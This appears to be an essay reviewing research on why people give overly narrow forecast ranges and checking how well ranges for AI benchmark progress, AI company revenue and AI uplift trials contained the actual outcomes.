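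The two groups' estimates were almost the same, 42.4% and 41.0%. The first group was nearly right, since the most common category contained 41.0% of people on average. The second group was 13 points too high, because the categories they chose contained only 28.0%. The first group's accuracy is also hard to reconcile with the naive sampling model. The largest category in a small sample tends to make up a larger share of the sample than of the population, so people who relied on a few remembered cases should have overestimated its share by more than 1.4 points.

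When the researchers asked people how sure they were of their chosen category, those who were less sure gave lower probabilities. But people who were extremely confident gave probabilities about 15 points higher than the first group's estimates of the largest category's share. That is too high, because even someone certain of having picked the largest category should give a probability no higher than that category's share. Soll and colleagues suggest that people roughly average the two kinds of uncertainty instead of combining them. Suppose you think the largest category contains 40% of people, you are 70% sure that you have picked it, and you think your category contains 20% if you haven't. The chance that a random person is in your category is then 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 20% = 34%, whereas averaging 70% and 40% gives 55%.

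This explanation works best for quantities that vary, such as commuting times or the scores of similar models. A quiz question about the year Mozart was born has only one correct answer, so there is no real distribution for people to copy, yet their ranges for such questions miss at least as badly. Soll and colleagues also studied members of the public, and leave open whether experts used to assessing risk would make the same mistake.

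### Narrow answers are more useful

People usually give estimates to someone who wants to use them. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster argue that people therefore balance accuracy against informativeness. A wider range is more likely to contain the answer but is less informative.

Listeners also value narrow answers highly. In one study, people compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300", knowing that the correct answer was 159. Ninety per cent preferred the first, even though only the second contained the answer. This preference may be reasonable, because the narrow estimate also gets the better interval score if both are treated as 90% ranges.

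The timing of rewards may strengthen advisers' preference for narrow answers. As Yaniv and Foster (1997) point out in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, a listener can tell at once whether a forecast is informative, but can't tell whether it is accurate until the outcome is known. An auditor who gives a developer a precise estimate of a safeguard's strength might be thanked that day, while evidence that the estimate was wrong could take months to arrive. The United Nations study only partly supports this argument, because it shows what people think of a single estimate, not whether they would keep trusting an adviser whose narrow ranges repeatedly missed the true value.

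In the 1997 paper, three groups of 43 or 44 students gave estimates for the same 42 general-knowledge questions. One group answered as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, choosing a level of precision they felt comfortable with, such as a decade or a century. Their ranges contained the truth 55% of the time. The second group gave 95% ranges, which contained the truth 43% of the time. The third gave a best guess with a plus-or-minus error, and those ranges contained the truth 45% of the time. The students asked for 95% ranges didn't give significantly wider ranges than the other groups, so they too may have been answering as they would in casual conversation.

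The median student in the 95% group would have needed ranges 17 times as wide to reach 95% coverage. If errors followed a bell curve, coverage of 43% would imply a factor of only 3.5. The actual factor was larger because 5.5% of the errors were more than ten times the width of the range. If someone who put the US population at 200 to 260 million made that range 17 times as wide, its lower end would fall below zero, so it's understandable that people resist giving such answers.

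The students' ranges still indicated how large their errors were. In the 95% group, a student's median error was, on average, about as large as the width of the range, and wider ranges went with larger errors (average correlation 0.76). Yaniv and Foster suggest reading an intuitive range as a sign of how large the error will be, not as limits that almost certainly contain the truth. On that reading, an evaluator who hasn't thought hard about probabilities and says "50 to 70" means "around 60, and I could easily be off by 20".

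The conflict between accuracy and informativeness is sharpest for people who know little. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people often gave answers they weren't confident enough in, especially when their knowledge was poor, even though they could make the answers as coarse as they liked. People who know enough can find an informative answer that is also safe, but people who know too little have to choose between the two, and many choose the informative answer. Letting people say "don't know" allowed them to avoid this choice.

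But a wish to be useful can't be the whole explanation. Soll and colleagues' participants were too confident even though they had no listener to please and earned more money for giving honest probabilities.

### Is part of the effect an artefact?

The philosophers Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern argue that narrow ranges can be reasonable guesses. Suppose three candidates, Joe, Don and Ron, have a 45%, 35% and 20% chance of winning an election. If a friend asks what will happen, "Joe will win" is a sensible reply, even though it is probably wrong. "Joe or Don" would be right 80% of the time but is less informative. Dorst and Mandelkern think people treat a request for a 90% range the same way, largely ignoring the unfamiliar words "90% confident" and giving a guess that balances accuracy against informativeness.

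If people narrow their ranges to be more informative, they should be less overprecise when a narrower answer isn't more informative. For example, when a researcher asks for a number that you are 90% sure is below the truth, "60 million" is no more specific than "50 million". Dorst and Mandelkern cite an experiment in which 80% ranges contained the truth 39% of the time when people gave the whole range at once, but 57% when they gave each end separately. They also simulated people with perfectly calibrated beliefs who narrowed their answers to be more informative, and the simulated ranges were badly overprecise.

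If people ignore the stated probability, their ranges should hardly change when researchers ask for a different probability. For a bell curve, a 99% range should be 2.2 times as wide as a 75% range, but Dorst and Mandelkern cite a study that found no significant difference between the widths people gave. Langnickel and Zeisberger (2016) found in *Do we measure overconfidence?* that people's confidence in their ranges didn't depend on the probability requested, though it differed greatly from person to person.

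The usual measure of overprecision therefore depends partly on the confidence level the researcher chooses. If people give the same ranges whatever level is requested, and 45% of those ranges contain the truth, they appear 45 points too confident when asked for 90% ranges but only 5 points too confident when asked for 50% ranges. Langnickel and Zeisberger instead compared how often the ranges contained the truth with how confident people said they were. They still found overconfidence, but it was moderate and more consistent.

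We can roughly estimate how much of the effect is an artefact. In another study that Dorst and Mandelkern cite, people who gave ten 90% ranges thought, on average, that about six of them were right. If such ranges contain the truth 45% of the time, they fall 45 points short of 90%. About 30 of those points arise because people give ranges that they don't themselves believe at the 90% level, and the other 15 because they are too sure of the ranges they give. The split will vary between studies, but neither part looks negligible.

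Dorst (2023), in *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, cautions that miscalibration alone doesn't prove irrationality. If someone draws a coin at random from an urn of 60 double-headed and 40 double-tailed coins and tosses it ten times, you should be 60% confident beforehand that each toss will land heads. But all ten will land the same way, so you are certain to look miscalibrated. Forecasts about AI that all depend on the same jump in capability can look miscalibrated for a similar reason. Dorst develops the argument for questions with two possible answers and suggests that it extends to ranges.

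These arguments are a better defense of the person who gives the range than of the range itself. If Ana tells a developer that 50 to 70 is her 90% range when it is an informative guess, she may be behaving as people normally do in conversation, but the developer will still underestimate the chance of a dangerous score.

### Can money make people give honest ranges?

One argument that narrow ranges are reasonable is that participants often have nothing to gain from giving a true 90% range. Dorst suspects it may be hard to design a payment that rewards one. If researchers pay for each range that contains the right answer, people will give huge ranges. If they pay people for having 90% of their ranges contain the right answer, someone with ten questions can give nine huge ranges and one that is sure to miss.

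The interval score defeats both tricks because it penalizes width on every question and penalizes misses heavily. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, confirm that it properly rewards an equal-tailed range, with 5% of the forecaster's belief on each side. They also show that it is essentially the only score that does so under some natural conditions.

But Dorst's doubt is justified for other kinds of range. Brehmer and Gneiting show that no score can properly reward "any range with a 90% chance of containing the truth" or, for most practical purposes, the shortest such range. This matters because researchers sometimes ask for the shortest range a person is 90% sure of, as Dorst and Mandelkern do in their own example.

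The shortest 90% range and the equal-tailed one are identical for a symmetrical bell curve, but they can differ a lot for a lopsided quantity. Suppose a red-teamer thinks each attempt to break a safeguard has an independent 1% chance of success. The shortest 90% range for the number of attempts needed is 1 to 230, while the equal-tailed range is about 6 to 299. A researcher who wants to pay people for honest ranges should therefore ask for the equal-tailed range.

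In *Overconfident for real?*, Krawczyk (2011) tested a payment scheme based on the same principle. People who were paid more for honest answers gave wider ranges than an unpaid comparison group, and their ranges contained the truth more often. The payments had a stronger effect than feedback or a warning about overconfidence. Krawczyk concludes that people give narrow ranges partly because they don't put in enough mental effort, though the result also fits Dorst and Mandelkern's view that people will stop guessing if they have a reason to.

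The wider evidence on payments is mixed. Krawczyk and Wilamowski (2022) note that surprisingly few experiments have tested whether incentives improve calibration. One early study found that they did. In another, by Yates, Lee and Bush, American participants looked more overconfident when the researchers inferred their confidence from how they valued a gamble on their answers than when participants stated their confidence directly.

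Some overprecision also remains when the usual explanations don't apply. *True overconfidence in interval estimates* tested people on artificially generated charts, where nobody could know more than anyone else, and still found patterns that are hard to reconcile with rational judgement. Some people were consistently more overconfident than others, which would be unlikely if the misses were only random error. Mannes and Moore found excess certainty in their temperature experiments, which didn't ask for ranges.

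## How often have ranges for AI progress contained the outcome?

Researchers have checked thousands of ranges for stock returns and economic growth, but only a few groups have given ranges or full probability distributions for AI progress that someone later compared with the outcome. Their results differ a lot. One crowd's ranges missed half of the first outcomes it forecast, while the ranges in a later survey contained the outcome nearly as often as they should have.

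### The 2021 benchmark contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool for the four years, or about $20 per person per question. Hypermind combined the answers to each question into one distribution, so the 90% ranges in the table come from the combined forecast rather than from any one person.

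| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome | Inside the 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy (classifying images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

If the four outcomes were independent, a calibrated crowd would miss two or more of them about 5% of the time. In both misses, AI improved faster than the crowd expected. Progress on robustness was slower than forecast.

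The forecast for MATH missed by a wide margin. The record was 6.9% when the contest opened, and the crowd thought even 20% was very unlikely. A much wider range would have been defensible, because researchers had tried few methods on MATH by then. On LAMBADA, an older language test, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's introduction.

The 50.3% result also came out on the day the forecasts resolved. If it had appeared a day later, the record at the deadline would have been about 7%, and the crowd's forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly optimistic. When progress comes in jumps that large, a range that reflects the forecaster's uncertainty has to cover the score both with and without the jump.

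The forecasts missed partly because Hypermind's website limited how wide some distributions could be. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who used the site, thought there was a 40% chance that Lifland's own MMLU range would have contained the outcome without the limit. But Lifland hadn't reached the limit on MATH, and was 90% sure that the outcome would have been above the top of the range even without a limit. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score using software with no such limit. The score AI reached in June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's distribution for 2026.

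*AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared the June 2023 results with Hypermind's next round of forecasts, made the previous summer. The best MATH score, 69.6%, was inside the crowd's range, but the best MMLU score, 86.4%, was far above its MMLU range. Over the two rounds, three of the six outcomes were outside the crowd's ranges, and the new miss was again on the high side.

GPT-4 set that MMLU record. A commenter on Steinhardt's post had stayed out of the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's result "many months before the public". Some of the uncertainty about AI benchmarks arises because the outcome may already be known inside a company, and forecasters outside it have to make their ranges wide enough to allow for what they can't see.

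Other forecasters did well on the same two questions. The outcomes were at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's distributions, and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. Two outcomes are too few to establish that anyone is calibrated, but they show that it was possible to predict the 2023 scores.

Steinhardt had also listed possible sources of gains on MATH, and could easily imagine them adding up to about 14 percentage points. The actual gain was 18 points. In hindsight, Steinhardt had forgotten two factors that roughly cancelled out. Newer models would train on more data, which added perhaps 2 points, and a new model might have less specialised mathematical training than the previous record holder, which subtracted about 1 point. A forecaster can miss several factors and still be accurate, so one accurate forecast is weak evidence that the forecaster's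 list was complete.

### Hundreds of ranges for 2025

The largest direct check of coverage comes from a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. It invited people to forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025 and ranked the 421 participants' forecasts on a leaderboard. Most participants came through the AI Digest's newsletter and X posts. About three-quarters reported some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

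Participants could choose to add an 80% range to each numerical forecast. Epoch AI reports the share of valid ranges that contained the outcome, which is enough to estimate the counts.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% (129 of 149) |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% (127 of 146) |
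| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% (91 of 130) |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% (109 of 127) |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% (101 of 132) |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% (64 of 111) |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% (81 of 111) |
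| **All seven questions** | | | **77% (702 of 906)** |

Taken together, the ranges contained the outcome 77% of the time, close to the intended 80%. For the five benchmarks alone, the figure was 81%. If errors follow a bell curve, the ranges needed to be only about 1.06 times as wide to reach 80%, compared with 2.7 times for the finance chiefs' 80% ranges.

There were only seven outcomes, though, so the 906 ranges are far from 906 independent tests. Treating each question as one observation gives an average coverage of 77%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. That result is consistent with forecasters who were well calibrated or somewhat too sure, but not with the severe overprecision of the finance chiefs. The true margin may be larger, because all seven outcomes depended on AI developments in the same year.

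Another weakness is that the respondents selected themselves. Only 35% to 39% of the people who answered each question gave a valid range. Someone who volunteers for a forecasting survey and then fills in an optional range is probably more comfortable with probabilities than most AI researchers or auditors. It is encouraging that a self-selected group of AI enthusiasts can give reasonable ranges, but we can't infer from this how often a typical evaluator would.

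Some of the outcomes are also uncertain. Epoch AI originally recorded 66.3% for OSWorld and later raised this to 72.6%. The text of the appendix with the coverage figures still uses the old number, so some of the OSWorld hits may really be misses. This can't change much, because coverage on the other six questions was 76%. The RE-Bench outcome covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so the 40.7% FrontierMath score came from a partly faulty test.

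Many ranges can contain the outcome even when the median forecast is far off. The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low, but 70% of the ranges contained the outcome. Based on the written explanations, Epoch AI suspects that some people neglected the existing trend and others overestimated companies' reluctance to report high scores on hacking tasks. For revenue, the median forecast was barely half of the outcome, but more than half of the ranges reached it. Most of the ranges that missed were presumably too low.

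Participants also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its risk assessments for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. If those probabilities were correct and the events were independent, the chance of all three happening was about 12%, so the result isn't strong evidence of poor calibration. Like other yes-or-no forecasts, these also can't show whether participants' expectations were too low or they were too certain.

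### Too slow or too narrow?

That ambiguity is central to another exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Some were experts in these fields, and others were superforecasters, generalists who had been highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The organisers offered incentives for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

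By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI outcomes. QuALITY tests understanding of long texts, and the last row covers AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
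|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

An equal-tailed 90% range leaves out results with less than a 5% chance of being matched or beaten. If each figure is the probability of a result at least as good as the actual one, the 90% ranges from the experts' combined distributions would have contained all four outcomes, and those from the superforecasters' would have missed only the Olympiad result. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several AI systems got a perfect score at the Olympiad a year later, in 2026, so that miss was not just a technicality about dates.

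We can roughly estimate how much of the error came from forecasts being centred in the wrong place and how much came from ranges being too narrow. If beliefs followed a bell curve, the 9.3% chance that superforecasters gave the MATH outcome puts it 1.3 standard deviations above the centre of their distribution. The same calculation gives 1.5 for MMLU, 0.8 for QuALITY and 2.0 for the Olympiad, for an average of 1.4. The experts' average is about 0.75. If forecasts were centred correctly, the average should be close to zero.

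If the stated distributions were too narrow, outcomes should scatter around those averages by more than one stated standard deviation. For both groups, they scattered by only about 0.5 standard deviations. Taken at face value, this means both groups mainly erred by underestimating the speed of AI progress, with no further sign that their distributions were too narrow.

But there are only four outcomes, and the same surge in AI capabilities affected them all, which would push them in the same direction and make their scatter look small. The group figures could also hide overprecision by individuals. If half of a group is sure progress will be slow and the other half is sure it will be fast, the group's combined distribution will be wide even though no member is uncertain.

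Steinhardt found a cleaner comparison of widths in the same tournament. In 2022, the AI experts' forecast for the best MATH score in 2024 had a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%. Steinhardt's had a median of 80.7% and a 95th percentile of 97.5%. A well-placed 95th percentile should have a 5% chance of being exceeded, but a year later the Metaculus crowd gave a 15% chance that the score would exceed the experts' and a 7% chance that it would exceed Steinhardt's. Since the medians were nearly equal, most of the difference came from width, and the extra 2.5 points at the top roughly halved the chance that the score would exceed the range.

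The superforecasters' upper limits looked worse by the same test. Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. The superforecasters' distributions were wider than the experts' but centred too low. However, Steinhardt was judging one forecast by another, and the Metaculus forecast could have been wrong.

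In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%. That summer, Google's Minerva model reached 50%, up from the earlier record of about 7%. This one gain was nearly as large as the two-year gain implied by their 95th percentile. The superforecasters raised their forecasts considerably in the final stage.

Both groups were too pessimistic about AI but too optimistic about clean energy. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. Because the errors ran in opposite directions, anyone who pooled the AI and climate questions would find misses on both sides and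 might wrongly conclude that the ranges were in the right place but too narrow.

Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups beat members of the public but not two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Those rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly.

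### Older forecasts about many kinds of progress

The direction of errors looks different in a larger set of questions. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examines forecasts that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. The tournament offered prize money and had 111 questions, which covered benchmarks, research papers, computing power and company values. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers.

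For each question, Prieto found where the outcome fell in the Metaculus crowd's distribution. If the crowd was calibrated, outcomes should be spread evenly over the percentiles, with a tenth below the 10th percentile, for example. A standard statistical test showed no significant departure from this pattern in the full set of questions. But the crowd had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of papers, and these two biases offset each other when the questions were pooled.

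Another of Prieto's findings suggests that the distributions' tails were too thin. When the crowd overestimated progress, the outcome was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. With good calibration, it would have been a quarter as likely. If the crowd overestimated progress on about half of the 69 questions, at least 17 outcomes were below the 10th percentile, when about 7 should have been.

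This is compatible with the statistical test, which can reject good calibration with 69 questions only if there is a gap of about 16 percentage points somewhere in the distribution. Having 17 outcomes below the 10th percentile instead of 7 is a gap of about 15 points, so outcomes could fall below a forecaster's ranges more than twice as often as they should and the forecaster would still pass.

The crowd did a little better than a guess that spread probability evenly over all the allowed values. On a scale where that guess gets zero, the crowd's average score was 0.70 on the AI questions, compared with 2.17 on all numerical questions on Metaculus. The AI questions may have been harder, or forecasters may have put less effort into them.

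The ranges in an earlier survey seem remarkably good. In 2016, Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when AI would reach various milestones. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, a review of the results several years later, only one outcome fell outside the experts' 90% ranges. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat humans at the video game Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't. They also thought AI would probably be writing high school history essays by 2023.

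The reviewer was much less impressed after looking at a second survey. Counting hits can also mislead when the forecast is a date, because long ranges will have few misses at first whether or not they are well calibrated. Until 2050, a range of 2020 to 2050 for some milestone can miss only if the milestone arrives before 2020.

Forecasts that people volunteer may err in the opposite direction. *2025 in AI predictions* collected public predictions about 2025 and found that they mostly overestimated AI progress. But it also notes that people who make striking predictions about next year are more likely to be those who expect a lot of progress. Tournament forecasters answer whatever the organisers ask, so their forecasts are a better guide to what informed people believe.

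### Forecasts that are still open

In November 2024 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher in machine learning security, published about 30 questions on the future of AI. For half of them, Carlini asked people for the probability of an event. For the others, they had to choose a low and a high value so that they were 90% sure the answer would be in between (Carlini, 2024, *You should forecast the future of AI*). Carlini offered to email participants every January from 2026 to 2030 to show them how their predictions were doing.

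Many of the 90% ranges people gave don't overlap, so some of them must miss whatever happens. Checking for overlap doesn't require waiting years for outcomes, but it only gives a minimum number of misses, because people who share the same mistake can give ranges that overlap and are all wrong.

Recent results already count against the most sceptical views on famous mathematical conjectures, one of Carlini's subjects. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry related to a question Paul Erdős posed in 1946. MIRI's *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026) quotes a mathematician who checked the result and called the problem "arguably the best known problem in Discrete Geometry". A few months later, another unreleased OpenAI model solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that had seen no progress on the main result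 for at least a decade (Willison, 2026).

thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company had also tried other major problems without success. Those failures matter when estimating how often AI succeeds, but not when forecasting whether it would settle any famous conjecture. Someone who was 90% sure in 2024 that AI wouldn't settle one before 2030 was wrong by more than three years.

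A much larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, has produced early results. It surveys more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the variation in the experts' forecasts came about equally from each person's own uncertainty and from disagreement between people.

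This split suggests overprecision. If each expert's stated uncertainty matched the size of that expert's errors, disagreement could be as large as uncertainty only if the experts' errors were unrelated. The errors would then nearly cancel out, and the average of more than 300 forecasts would be almost perfect. That is hard to believe, because the experts read the same news and use the same models. If their errors instead had a correlation of 0.5, for example, the true errors would be about 1.4 times as large as the experts allowed for, and bell-curve 90% ranges would contain only about 76% of outcomes. Any positive correlation would mean that the experts were too sure on average.

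The first outcomes also suggest that the average forecast is far from perfect. In late 2025, the panel predicted the best score AI would reach in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast was 14%, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

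One reason for caution, raised in a reader's comment on that article, is that the relevant set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The best earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three. Each extra solution raises the score by nearly 7 percentage points, and the experts' 14% amounted to about two problems. The question also counts the best result of any model on a changing set of problems, so luck can raise the record but not lower it. A good range had to allow for that luck as well as for real progress.

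In spring 2026, the panel predicted the "time horizon" that AI would reach by the end of the year. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates this horizon as the time a human expert would need for software tasks that a model completes at a given success rate. For 80% success, the median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR measured a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

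Both results are comparisons with median forecasts, so they show that the panel's central expectations were too low or soon would be, but not how many individual ranges missed. The panel did give a checkable range for the value of leading AI companies per employee in 2026. The median expert gave a 25% chance of $13 million or less and a 25% chance of $21 million or more, so the 50% range is $13 million to $21 million.

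In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey and now works at METR, forecast the time horizon that AI models would reach at 50% success by the end of the year. Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about 5 hours, but a new model had reached about 12 hours by February. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) explains why Cotra thought within weeks that the forecast was much too low. Cotra now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

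The new measurement was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. Cotra doubted that METR would be able to measure the true horizon through the rest of the year. If it can't, nobody will know for certain whether the outcome fell outside the original range. This case shows a skilled forecaster abandoning a range, which is different from an outcome falling outside one.

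Early reports on forecasts like these will mostly be about people who expected too little progress, because a record score can only rise. A forecast that is too low can be proved wrong months before the deadline, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline passes. A fair count of the panel's hits and misses therefore has to wait until every question in a set has an answer. The same applies to the 2026 edition of the AI Digest survey, whose results are still to come.

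### Horizons and kinds of quantity

Del Negro found that US economists seemed too certain only when they forecast more than a year ahead. AI forecasts don't show this pattern. The first Hypermind round and the AI Digest survey both looked about a year ahead, yet two of four outcomes fell outside Hypermind's 90% ranges, and 77% of the survey's 80% ranges contained the outcome. Prieto found no relationship between how far ahead Metaculus forecasts looked and how accurate they were, with or without allowing for the type of question.

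One possible reason is that economists forecasting this year's growth already have data for part of the year. The current record on an AI benchmark is much less useful to forecasters, because a single new model can double it overnight. Forecast accuracy may therefore depend more on how recently the last jump happened than on how far away the deadline is. The AI Digest survey was open before and after OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best reported FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI found that, for the same target date, the median forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the outcome, while the median made afterwards was about 10% above it.

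In that survey, coverage was 81% for the benchmarks but only 65% for revenue and public concern together (145 of 222 ranges). Two non-benchmark questions are too few to show that benchmarks are generally easier to forecast, but there are reasons to expect it. Benchmarks have published trends and usually a fixed maximum. The best SWE-Bench Verified score was already about 72%, so only 28 points were left to gain, and a fairly ordinary range could cover most of them. A maximum can't explain everything, though, since coverage was nearly as high for OSWorld, where the record started at 24.5%.

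Revenue has no such ceiling and grows by multiples. Many participants seem to have assumed that the companies' revenue would double or triple. The survey also gave them a partly outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, compared with the actual $30.4 billion. For a quantity like this, a range of "$16 billion, give or take $5 billion" is much less cautious than it sounds, because it leaves out the possibility that the assumed growth rate is wrong.

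The direction of the errors also depended on the quantity being forecast. Forecasters in several of these exercises underestimated benchmark scores, but the Metaculus crowd overestimated growth in computing power and research papers, and the AI Digest's participants overestimated public concern. Raising every estimate because AI beat expectations on MATH would therefore make some forecasts worse. Widening the ranges would be safer than shifting them all, at least until there are enough outcomes of each kind to show a consistent bias.

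People give very wide ranges for the longest horizons. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the superforecasters' 90% range for the arrival of advanced AI was 2035 to 2120, and the experts' was 2029 to 2097. An early arrival could prove either range wrong within a few years, but nobody will know until 2120 whether the superforecasters' range should have extended later.

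## How well did forecasters predict trials of people using AI?

An uplift trial compares people who have AI help with people who don't. Forecasts of these trials are easier to check than most forecasts about AI, because the researchers define the outcome in advance and know the result within months. Researchers collected predictions for two prominent trials, one in a biology laboratory and one in software development. In both, the typical forecaster expected AI to help considerably, but the main measure showed no benefit.

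### Novices in a laboratory

In summer 2025, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of molecular biology tasks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main outcome was the share of each group that completed all three core tasks.

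The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict that share for each group. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table also shows the success rates that the trial's researchers assumed when calculating how many participants they needed.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
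| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 30 biosecurity experts | between 8% and 30% | between 16% and 40% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Trial researchers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| **Result** | **6.6% (5 of 76)** | **5.2% (4 of 77)** |

The superforecasters were the most accurate and the virologists the least, but the groups were small and none of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant. The gap between the virologists and everyone else on the AI group's success rate came nearest to significance (p = 0.065). When the researchers repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the three groups kept the same order more than 75% of the time, so the ranking is likely but far from certain.

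A forecaster can be right about the underlying success rate and still miss a trial's result, because a small group of participants may be lucky or unlucky. If 12% of novices like these would succeed with the internet alone, a group of 76 would have five or fewer successes about 9% of the time, so the median forecast for the internet group might have been right about novices in general. Luck can't plausibly explain the miss for the AI group. If the true rate were 27%, a group of 77 would have four or fewer successes about once in a million trials. Even at the superforecasters' 16%, it would happen less than 0.5% of the time.

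The trial is much less informative about the uplift. The overall medians of 12% and 27% imply that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success by 2.25. Hong and colleagues measured a ratio of 0.79, but the 95% confidence interval, 0.24 to 2.62, includes 2.25. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result". Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio to about 1.2.

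To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of five tasks after the trial. This gave a ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks, with a 95% credible interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The virologists' medians of 30% and 40% imply a ratio of 1.33, while the superforecasters' imply about 2. So the virologists, who were worst at predicting success rates, may have been best at predicting how much difference AI would make. This is weak evidence, since the ratio of two medians needn't match the ratio a typical virologist had in mind.

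Predicting the share of people who complete three tasks is hard partly because errors on the separate tasks compound. Someone who overestimates the chance of success on each task by a factor of 1.5, then multiplies the three chances together, gets an answer 3.4 times too high. Multiplying would also have been a mistake because largely the same people succeeded at each task. In the internet group, 55%, 18% and 12% of participants succeeded at the separate tasks. If success on one were unrelated to success on another, about 1% would have completed all three, but 6.6% did. The task with the 55% success rate was also much easier for novices than the researchers had expected, although the other two were harder.

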